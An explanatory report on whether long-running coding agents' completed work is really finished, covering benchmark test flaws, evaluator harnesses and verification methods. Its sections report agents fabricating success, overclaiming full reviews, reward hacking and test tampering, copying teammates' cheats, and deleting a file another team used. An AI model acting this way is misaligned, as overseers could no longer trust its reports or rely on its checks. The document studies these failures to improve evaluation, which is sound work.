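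The recall figure covers only claims the researchers had extracted and could judge, so the detector may miss others. The detector also checks only whether the report matches the record, and doesn't test whether the software meets the requirements. In the AdaLoRA case from DeployBench, the agent could have accurately reported that the toy test had passed, although the installation was broken. A harness could still run a detector like this whenever an agent claimed to be finished, and send back any claim the record didn't support. The researchers haven't tested whether that would improve the software. They also warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector might learn to evade it.

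### Why failed runs are longer

Records of agents' runs seem to be direct evidence that long runs go wrong. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, examined 40 runs by each of three agents. One of them, RepairAgent, averaged 40 iterations in failed runs and 22 in successful ones. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared three agents on two versions of SWE-bench and found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones.

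Agents tend to stop when they succeed and continue when they don't, which is one reason these differences don't show that length causes failure. RepairAgent keeps trying until it finds a fix or reaches its limit of 40 iterations, so an average of 40 for failed runs means that practically all of them reached the limit. Bouzenia and Pradel found no such gap for AutoCodeRover, whose runs averaged about six iterations whether they succeeded or failed. AutoCodeRover submits its fix without testing it, so it gets no test failure to respond to.

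How long a failed run lasts also depends on when the agent gives up. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, a Qwen agent's failed runs averaged 48.5 minutes, and it exhausted its budget in 37.3% of attempts. A Claude Haiku agent's failed runs averaged 7.7 minutes, and it never exhausted its budget.

Another reason is that hard tasks take longer and fail more often. Suppose an agent always takes 30 steps on an easy task and 60 on a hard one. It attempts 100 of each and succeeds on 90 of the easy tasks and 30 of the hard ones.

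| | Easy tasks (30 steps) | Hard tasks (60 steps) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 90 | 30 | 37.5 steps |
| Failed runs | 10 | 70 | 56.3 steps |

Failed runs are 50% longer on average, although length has no effect on success at either level of difficulty.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tested this explanation with 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. When they compared each agent's successes with its failures, the failures were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. They then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. In that comparison, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps versus 39.6 for failed runs.

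The second comparison removes the effect of difficulty but introduces differences between agents. The agents that succeed on a task are often the better ones, and they may work more thoroughly. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents with higher success rates read more code before their first edit and spent more of their steps on testing. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), which covers 143,209 runs, reports that working habits also vary between agents that perform about equally well. So the reversal shows that the usual comparison can't establish that longer runs are worse, but it doesn't show that they are better.

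Comparing repeated runs by one agent on one task would remove both problems. Such data should be plentiful, since 28.0% of the model-task combinations in *ScienceIDE* had both a success and a failure within the first three valid attempts. But even in these comparisons, a run might be long because it had already gone wrong.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Failure as a Process* that this happens often. They studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench by seven models in three harnesses. A model drafted labels for each run, and two people checked them. The labels marked the error that decided the outcome and the step after which the agent never got back on track. The median failed run had 27 steps, and the decisive error came at a median of step 7. In 82% of the failed runs, the agent kept working long after it could no longer recover.

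In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder and saw the first sign of trouble at step 23.

After seven steps the context is usually still short, so context degradation can't easily explain most of these errors. But the annotators knew that each run had failed, which may have led them to see an early misstep as decisive. Some decisive errors also came much later than the median, and few of these runs were nearly as long as runs that take days.

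In 26% of the same runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, and 84% of those fabrications began at or after the point where the run could no longer be rescued. Zhao and colleagues also had a separate model read partial records and judge whether a run had already failed. It recognised 18.2% of the failed cases when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the task's requirements. An outside check therefore works better when it has the requirements, but this one still missed most failures.

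### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Accounts of single runs cover much larger projects. In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness that split the work of building an application among three agents. A planner expanded a request of a few sentences into a full specification. A generator wrote the code in stages, called sprints. An evaluator opened the running application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and sent failed work back with a list of faults.

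Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. This set the acceptance criteria before any code was written. One sprint, for a level editor, had 27 criteria.

The first large test used Claude Opus 4.5 and a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. A single agent produced an application that looked right at first, but the game didn't work. Characters appeared on the screen, but nothing responded to the controls because the code that defined the characters wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game. With all three agents, the game was playable, although one level had a wall too high to jump over.

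The three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much as the solo run. It also had a detailed specification and extra design instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evaluator. A single agent with the same budget and an instruction to play the game might have found the fault too. Some of the difference could also be luck, since there was only one run of each kind.

At first, the evaluator tested superficially, and when it found real faults, it argued that they didn't matter and approved the work. The engineer read its logs for decisions a person would have made differently and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. Even then, it missed bugs in hard-to-reach features. Using a separate evaluator therefore doesn't guarantee strict review, but Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

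With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints and ran the evaluator only after the generator finished a build. The new harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124, and the generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours. But the first version the generator handed over didn't let users move clips along the timeline, a basic function that the specification required. In the second round, the evaluator found that the recording button switched on and off without recording anything.

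Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone, and that the range of tasks models can do reliably alone grows as they improve. Users have difficulty knowing whether a task falls within that range. The music program, for example, looked impressive in both rounds, and only a check against the specification revealed what was missing.

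### A compiler and a browser

The best-known long run produced Anthropic's C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can execute. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents using Opus 4.6 wrote 100,000 lines in nearly 2,000 sessions, for $20,000. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarises a review of the code by Chris Lattner, the creator of the compiler toolkit LLVM, who was generally impressed.

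The run was not fully independent, because Carlini had to design the tests, the working environment and the feedback that kept the agents on course (sahilds1, *Link*, 2026). The compiler also has limitations that Carlini couldn't fix, including the lack of a 16-bit compiler for x86 processors. InfoQ (2026) qualified the claim of independence in its headline, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost*.

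The compiler is weak evidence about long contexts because the individual sessions were short. The whole run took two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026). Even if all 16 agents had worked around the clock, the average session would have lasted under three hours and contributed about 50 lines to the final program. A compiler is also unusually easy to check, because existing programs such as Linux can be used to test whether it builds them and whether they run.

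Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, attempted a larger task in January 2026. Its *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working at once on a single project and writing over a million lines of code. One of the projects was a web browser called FastRender. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, explains that some agents planned the work and others carried it out. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project was complete, which gave the run an outside check on completion.

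FastRender uses existing libraries for some of the hardest work, including html5ever for reading web pages and Taffy for laying out parts of them, so it wasn't built entirely from scratch. It did run, and *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview with the engineer behind the project, refers to screenshots Willison took while trying it. Four days later, Willison predicted that a small team using AI would build a production-grade browser by 2029, which implies that FastRender wasn't one yet.

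### The dispute over unattended runs

In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, the software trainer Jason Gorman (2026) rejects the browser and the compiler as evidence, writing that they "didn't work". He says nobody has corroborated evidence of a reliable long run without supervision. He thinks people who report such runs have usually missed the faults, because the agent declared success and carried on, which he calls "silent failing".

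"Didn't work" is too strong for the compiler, since it builds Linux. Gorman also cites *mutation testing*, in which a tool inserts small faults into a program to see whether its tests detect them. Poor results show that the tests could miss a fault, but they don't show that the program has one. The logs from real sessions do, however, support the narrower point that agents often report success when the work isn't finished.

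Gorman is also right that these projects don't establish reliability, which is how often an agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds on only 5% of such projects would still produce an occasional success, and companies have more reason to publish a success than a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds on at least 90% of comparable projects would take 29 successes in a row. No company has published such a series for projects of this size.

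Single failures are equally limited as evidence. Dex Horthy's experiment at HumanLayer ended with the company abandoning its agents' code. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the team had deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents could recover from it, which is a harsher test than most teams would set. The agents didn't recover, and the program ended up with four processes exchanging messages through several different channels. Horthy also ran a small part of SlopCodeBench, on which Fable and Sol each fully passed 10 of 30 checkpoints, but he says the sample is too small to be conclusive.

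Horthy and Gorman both have a commercial interest in human supervision, since one sells tools for it and the other sells training in programming practices. Anthropic, which has the opposite interest, argues that better models need less support from the harness, and its own projects illustrate this. *Building a c compiler with a team of parallel claudes* (skybrian, 2026) quotes Carlini's account that Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to produce a compiler that could pass large test suites. Opus 4.6 then produced one that could build Linux. In the application harness, the engineer dropped the context resets once context anxiety had faded, and later dropped the sprints. This progress counts against Gorman's further suggestion that nobody will ever get this kind of technology to run reliably unattended.

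The two sides are partly talking about different things. Horthy accepts that agents are very good at well-defined tasks, but objects to leaving them in charge of a program through a long series of changes. Anthropic's music program was a single build from one specification, finished in an afternoon. Anthropic's account ends with a working application, so it doesn't cover the following months of changes to the code, which are Horthy's concern.

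## Whether passing the tests means the work is finished

Most of the success rates in these experiments come from hidden tests, and most outside checks on completion would run tests too. Both depend on the assumption that an edit solves the issue if the tests for the fix pass, and that it hasn't broken anything else if the older tests still pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* spelled out this assumption in August 2024.

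Tests can pass when the work is unfinished and fail when it is finished. For example, tests that try only valid users will pass even if auth.ts lets everyone in, and a test that requires one exact error message will fail a correct fix that words it differently. A harness that stopped the agent only when such tests passed would end the first run too early and continue the second unnecessarily.

The two errors can cancel out in a benchmark score. Suppose that 50 of 100 solutions are correct, and that the tests fail 10 correct solutions and pass 10 incorrect ones. The score is 50%, the same as the true rate, even though the test results are wrong for 20 of the solutions. Auditors therefore have to examine individual solutions and tests.

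### Differential testing

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, audited 877 patches (sets of code changes) that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They came from three agents. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix, so damage elsewhere in the project can go unnoticed. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, some of the patches failed:

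| Agent | Patches that passed the benchmark | Failed the full set of tests | Benchmark score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 53.0% | 49.2% |

The full set can also miss faults, so they turned to *differential testing*, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for differences in behaviour. Nobody has to work out the right answers in advance, because the second version supplies them. Here the two versions were the agent's patch and the developers' patch. The researchers' tool, PatchDiff, works in three steps:

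1. It runs the project's tests to find functions that they call directly and that lead to code either patch changed.
2. A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads both patches and writes new tests intended to pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. The tool runs each new test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

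One of the patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library that raises an error when code tries to create a point with imaginary coordinates. A bug caused the same error for ordinary points when automatic evaluation was off. CodeStory's patch skipped the coordinate check in that mode, which removed the false error and passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff generated a test that tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation was off. The developers' version correctly raised an error, but CodeStory's version created the point.

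PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the 877 patches behaved differently from the developers' solutions. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, since many other solutions might be acceptable. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that differed and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, usually because the issue report didn't specify the behaviour. Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed all the developers' tests.

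From this sample, they estimate that 11% of the patches that passed the benchmark were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. The range is wide mostly because the requests were vague, and better tests wouldn't narrow it until someone decided what the software should do.

Differential testing also needs a second version to compare against, which a new feature usually lacks. It suits a rewrite meant to leave behaviour unchanged, because the old program can serve as the reference.

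### Patches that maintainers would merge

A patch can behave correctly and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, the developers who look after the code and decide which changes to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

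The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed the tests. Across the five models, the benchmark score was on average 24 points higher than the adjusted merge rate. The maintainers could give three main reasons for a rejection:

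- *Core functionality.* The patch doesn't fix the issue, or the fix has bugs.
- *Damage to other code.* The patch fixes the issue but breaks something else.
- *Code quality.* The patch works but is wordy, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

The first two mean that the tests accepted faulty work. The third may or may not, depending on the acceptance criteria. A team that has to maintain the code for years may reasonably consider it unfinished, but someone who needs a script for one afternoon probably wouldn't. The reasons for failure also differed between models. Claude Opus 4's patches passed the maintainers' review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of them failed only on code quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

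Code quality probably explains much of the gap between METR's figure of one half and Wang and colleagues' estimate of 11%. The maintainers' decisions are also a noisy standard, since they rejected about a third of the work their own projects had accepted. METR therefore tried a looser standard, which a patch met if it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met it, and the agents' scores were still roughly half of what the tests indicated.

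The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The tasks were also small, and the human patches changed about 17 lines on average. A long run can change thousands of lines, which leaves more room for faults that no test covers and for code that nobody wants to maintain.

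### Sound solutions that fail

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI selected the 138 of the 500 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one.

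They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the request didn't mention. For example, one task from the pylint project is to make type hints appear in diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the request doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses any other name fails before the tests begin.

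In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had requested. One SymPy task describes only a missing root in an equation-solving function, but the developers had fixed three separate issues at once, and their tests cover all three. Models often fixed only the issue described and failed the tests. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the share of flawed tasks in the full set would be 16%, still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated earlier.

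METR found fewer wrongful rejections. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. With so few cases, the true share of such issues could be anywhere up to 19%. The maintainers also applied a higher standard than the tests, so they probably would have rejected a working patch if they disliked its style. The two figures measure somewhat different things, because OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a working solution, while METR's maintainers reviewed a few particular solutions.

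Unfair tests also give an advantage to models that have seen the answer. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require an edit_only parameter that the request doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced it. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the human fix or exact details of the request. Passing the tests for such a task is partly evidence of what was in the training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

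OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. Many had overly strict tests or requests that left out what the tests required, faults that OpenAI had found before. But some had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because weak tests let solutions pass and so don't produce the puzzling failures that would lead a filter to flag a task.

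These flaws affect other results that rely on SWE-bench Pro. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, three models reviewed finished work from that benchmark and gave it a 73%, 77% and 61% chance of being correct, while the tests passed 35%, 22% and 27% of it. If the tests had wrongly rejected sound work in another 30% of cases, the true success rates would have been 65%, 52% and 57%. These rates are still below the models' estimates, so the overconfidence is probably real, although faulty tests may exaggerate it.

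### Planting faults in the code

A team can use mutation testing, the technique Gorman cites, to check how much its own tests miss. A tool plants small faults in the program, each in a separate copy. In auth.ts, it might reverse the comparison that decides whether a login has expired, or delete the line that records a failed attempt. This requires only working code and its tests, not a reference solution.

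If the tool plants 50 faults and the tests catch 35, they miss 15, or 30%. With a sample this small, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 19% to 44%. Some planted changes are harmless, such as a change to a line whose result is never used. If five of the 15 were harmless, the tests would have missed 10 of 45 real faults, or 22%.

The 30% applies to small mistakes in existing code, and an agent's faults are often different. Of the 22 wrong patches that Wang and colleagues identified, 11 fixed the issue but broke something else, 6 fixed only part of it, 3 added unnecessary changes that altered the program's behaviour, and 2 contained plain coding errors, the only kind that closely resembles a typical planted fault.

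Missing work is a particular problem because a tool can't plant a fault in code that nobody has written. In ChainSWE, agents made far more incomplete edits than excessive ones. Of the 77 patches that Wang and colleagues inspected, however, 21 differed from the developers' patch because the agent had added something and only 4 because it had left something out. The benchmark's tests had probably already filtered out many of the incomplete patches, which wouldn't happen in a project whose tests don't cover the new feature.

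Mutation testing also can't detect a misunderstanding shared by the code and its tests. If the user wanted logins to expire after 30 minutes but the agent uses 30 days in both the code and the tests, the tests may catch every planted fault and still pass the incorrect program.

Tests with a high catch rate can still be unfair to correct solutions. The pylint tests that require the name get_annotation would catch any planted fault that changed the name, but they also reject correct solutions that use a different one. To measure how often tests do this, a team would have to run them on several correct solutions written independently and count how many fail.

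### Passing the check without doing the task

Faulty work can pass tests by accident, but an agent can also make it pass deliberately, for example by writing code that only produces the answers the tests expect, or by changing the tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) calls this *reward hacking* and defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents sometimes do it even when told not to.

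Cheating is hard to count because a successful cheat looks like a pass. Researchers usually rely on people or language models to read the records, but Efroni warns that both can be unreliable. NIST, the US standards agency, used human review to confirm cases in which agents had solved evaluation tasks with information they weren't supposed to have, but cautions that its search may have missed others. Efroni's alternative is to build opportunities to cheat into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one.

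The security company Gray Swan launched the widest recent comparison of models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some of the rates below come from the tracker and the rest from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
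| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences among the top models are uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, so the choice of model strongly affects how reliably a passed test indicates that the work is finished.

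Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a test. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates therefore include agents that reached a goal by crossing a boundary. Gray Swan also chose the scenarios, so the rates are better for comparing models than for estimating how often an agent will cheat in ordinary work. Evidence from ordinary work is limited. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users have reported publicly, including 217 of reward hacking and 45 of tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and the number of runs without an incident is unknown.

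### Cheating that spreads between agents

Long projects increasingly involve many agents that read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail, and instructions not to cheat to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the test.

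When a test in this set-up rejects finished work, an honest agent fails, and the only way to pass is to submit worse work, which the test then wrongly accepts.

Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that didn't receive it. Telling an agent that passing the tests is what counts may therefore encourage cheating, even if the harness also forbids cheating.

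Seeing a teammate's cheat had a larger effect. Once the team's shared record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One example was enough to produce most of the effect:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
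| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more of them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The record nearly always marked the cheats as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record not only makes cheating seem allowed but also shows agents code that passes a test they can't pass honestly. Adding a note to the record that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for Luna.

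The habit carried over to new problems mainly through the conversation. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. A context reset largely removes this effect of earlier history, which has little to do with context length.

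Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. No work was marked as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12%. In a separate experiment with teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label.

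Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the study. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, which is the most useful response because a developer can then correct the test. It was the only Anthropic model tested, though, and Vaid cites other research in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and every problem had a faulty test. The rates therefore don't indicate how often cheating starts in real projects, where many tests are sound. But OpenAI's audits found tests that reject correct work even in benchmarks that experts had checked, so agents on long projects will probably encounter such tests.

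## An evaluation that would show a long task is finished

A team that lets an agent work unattended has to decide whether to accept the result. Suppose an online shop stores each order's total as a decimal number, which causes small rounding errors. A developer asks a coding agent to convert all two million totals to whole cents and update every part of the shop that uses them. Six hours later, the agent reports that this *database migration* is complete. The shop is invented, but many of the faults covered by the following checks come from real work.

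### Criteria written before the work

The team writes the acceptance criteria before seeing the result, and gives each one a check that can fail. If it wrote them afterward, it might settle for whatever the agent built.

| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| No order disappears | Count the orders before and after |
| Every total keeps its value | Compare each new total with the old one, including negative and empty totals |
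| Refunds return what the customer paid | Refund one order in each currency in the payment company's test system |
| Searches stay fast | Look for the same indexes in new, upgraded and recovered databases |
| An interrupted migration can restart | Stop it halfway, restart it and compare the totals again |
| The shop stays open | Place orders during the migration and look for them afterwards |

An *index* lets a database find rows without reading the whole table. The requirement for indexes resembles one from a real session in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. A developer wanted the same indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. The agent passed two tests of this and reported "All tasks complete", but its code skipped the indexes if a table already had a key made of several columns. If a criterion lists the starting conditions, testers know which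 cases to try.

According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a task is clear enough if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on the result. The experts would agree on whether a named index exists, but they could disagree about what is fast, so "Searches stay fast" fails that standard on its own. Anthropic also recommends that the task description cover everything the tests check. The agent should therefore see the requirements, including the index names, but not the tests.

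### A frozen version on a clean machine

When the agent stops, the harness records the *commit identifier*, which identifies the exact version of the code, and removes the agent's permission to change that code. Every later result refers to that version. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats any further edit as a new version that has not been evaluated. Without this rule, the agent could pass the tests, tidy the refund code and deliver an untested version. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) applies a similar standard to bug fixes. A fix counts as complete only if the agent's last passed checks ran on the final code and the same checks pass again after the agent has stopped.

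The team then builds the frozen version on a new machine, with a fresh copy of the database. This exposes any dependency missing from the work, such as a package the agent installed by hand. The machine should also hold no trace of earlier attempts. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the code history left by previous trials.

Each test can pass, fail or never start. In one of Gao's runs, the agent's edit broke the function that Django uses to launch commands. The test program needed that function, so neither of the requested test suites started, yet the agent claimed a fix. The team can find the cause of such a problem by running the same tests on the original code. If the tests start there but not on the frozen version, the agent's change is probably the cause. If they start on neither, the machine is probably faulty and the result isn't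 evidence about the agent. The team should also check how many tests ran, because some test programs report success after finding no tests.

### Hidden tests and tests of the whole shop

Someone other than the agent writes the hidden tests from the criteria, without reading the agent's code. These tests run the migration on a copy of the shop's real data, because years of orders contain cases that nobody would think to invent. End-to-end tests then place an order, pay for it and request a refund, as a customer would. Tests that replace part of the system with a stand-in (a *mock*) are faster but can miss the fault. Gao describes a Django patch that passed checks with a mock but failed when the real migrations ran.

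The hidden tests also need to be checked. Anthropic advises writing a *reference solution*, a version known to be correct, and confirming that it passes, which can reveal tests that are too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. After corrections and a move to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. A test of money totals could easily be too strict in the same way.

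To find tests that are too weak, *Veritas* (2026) removed one piece from the reference solution and reran the tests. In 36 of the 106 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, the incomplete version still passed every test. This method complements mutation testing, which can't imitate missing work. A new migration has no reference solution, but the team can apply the same method to the agent's version once it passes. If the team deletes the code that creates the indexes and every test still passes, the tests don't cover that requirement.

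### Delivery and the agent's report

A version that passes every test may never have reached the shop's servers. The team can read the commit identifier from the running program, inspect the columns in the live database, and compare both with the frozen version. A general health check isn't enough. In another session from the same study of work reports, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version, and the new one hadn't started.

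Next, the team compares each claim in the agent's report with the record of the run. The claims in this table are invented.

| Claim | What the record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All two million orders converted | A log of 2,000,000 conversions on a test copy | True of the test copy only |
| All tests pass | 212 passed tests, then an edit to the refund code | Out of date |
| Refunds work in every currency | Refund tests in dollars only | Unsupported |
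| All code that uses totals updated | A search that found 41 files, of which the agent opened 33 | Unsupported |

An agent's claim to have covered everything deserves particular suspicion. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. The five review tasks were designed to demand thoroughness, so the rates may be lower in other work.

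The team should score the report separately from the migration. An accurate report of an unfinished migration is useful because someone can use it to complete the rest. But if the reporting score only penalises false claims, an agent can score well by claiming almost nothing. The study of work reports suggests testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same score for the work, and the accurate one should get the best score for reporting.

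### What a person has to judge

After every check has passed, a person still has to judge whether a four-minute slowdown at checkout was acceptable and whether other developers will understand the new code. A person also has to approve deleting the old totals, because nobody can undo the deletion once the backups expire. The reviewer's job is easier if the team presents these decisions with the relevant evidence instead of several thousand changed lines.

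A language model could make some of these judgements, but it may accept confident claims too easily. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether five models could distinguish real successes from false ones in simulated customer service. The score was the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 50%. No model scored above 65%, even with the full specification of the correct result. The models tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. The five included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind today's best models. FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, did much better, though it had the easier job of comparing claims with a record.

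### Why checks should fail in different ways

The value of an additional check depends on which faults it catches. Suppose that 1,000 migrations have passed the agents' own checks and 70% of them are finished, as Luo and colleagues' average rates would give if half of all migrations had been correct before those checks. The team then runs outside tests that 95% of the finished migrations pass. The table compares tests that 10% of the unfinished migrations pass with tests that 60% of them pass. All these numbers are invented.

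| Outside tests | Finished migrations that pass | Unfinished migrations that pass | Share of passes that are finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Pass 10% of unfinished work | 665 | 30 | 96% |
| Pass 60% of unfinished work | 665 | 180 | 79% |

The same tests could produce both results. They might miss only 10% of faults that somebody planted at random but 60% of the faults that the agent's own check had already missed, because those are the faults that neither check looks for. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes measuring this overlap as a ratio:

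ratio = miss rate on the builder's own faults / miss rate on independently planted faults

A ratio of 1 means the checker is no more likely to miss the builder's faults than anyone else's. For the faults that survived the agent's own check, the ratio here would be 0.60 / 0.10, or 6. A team that measured its tests only on planted faults would expect 96% of the accepted migrations to be finished, but only 79% were.

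In the shop, such a fault could arise if the agent assumed that every currency has cents. The payment company expects amounts in each currency's smallest unit, which for yen is the yen itself. The agent stores ¥5,000 as 500,000 and sends that number with a refund request, so the customer would get back 100 times the correct amount. The website still shows the right total because it divides the stored number by 100, and the agent's tests pass because they use dollars.

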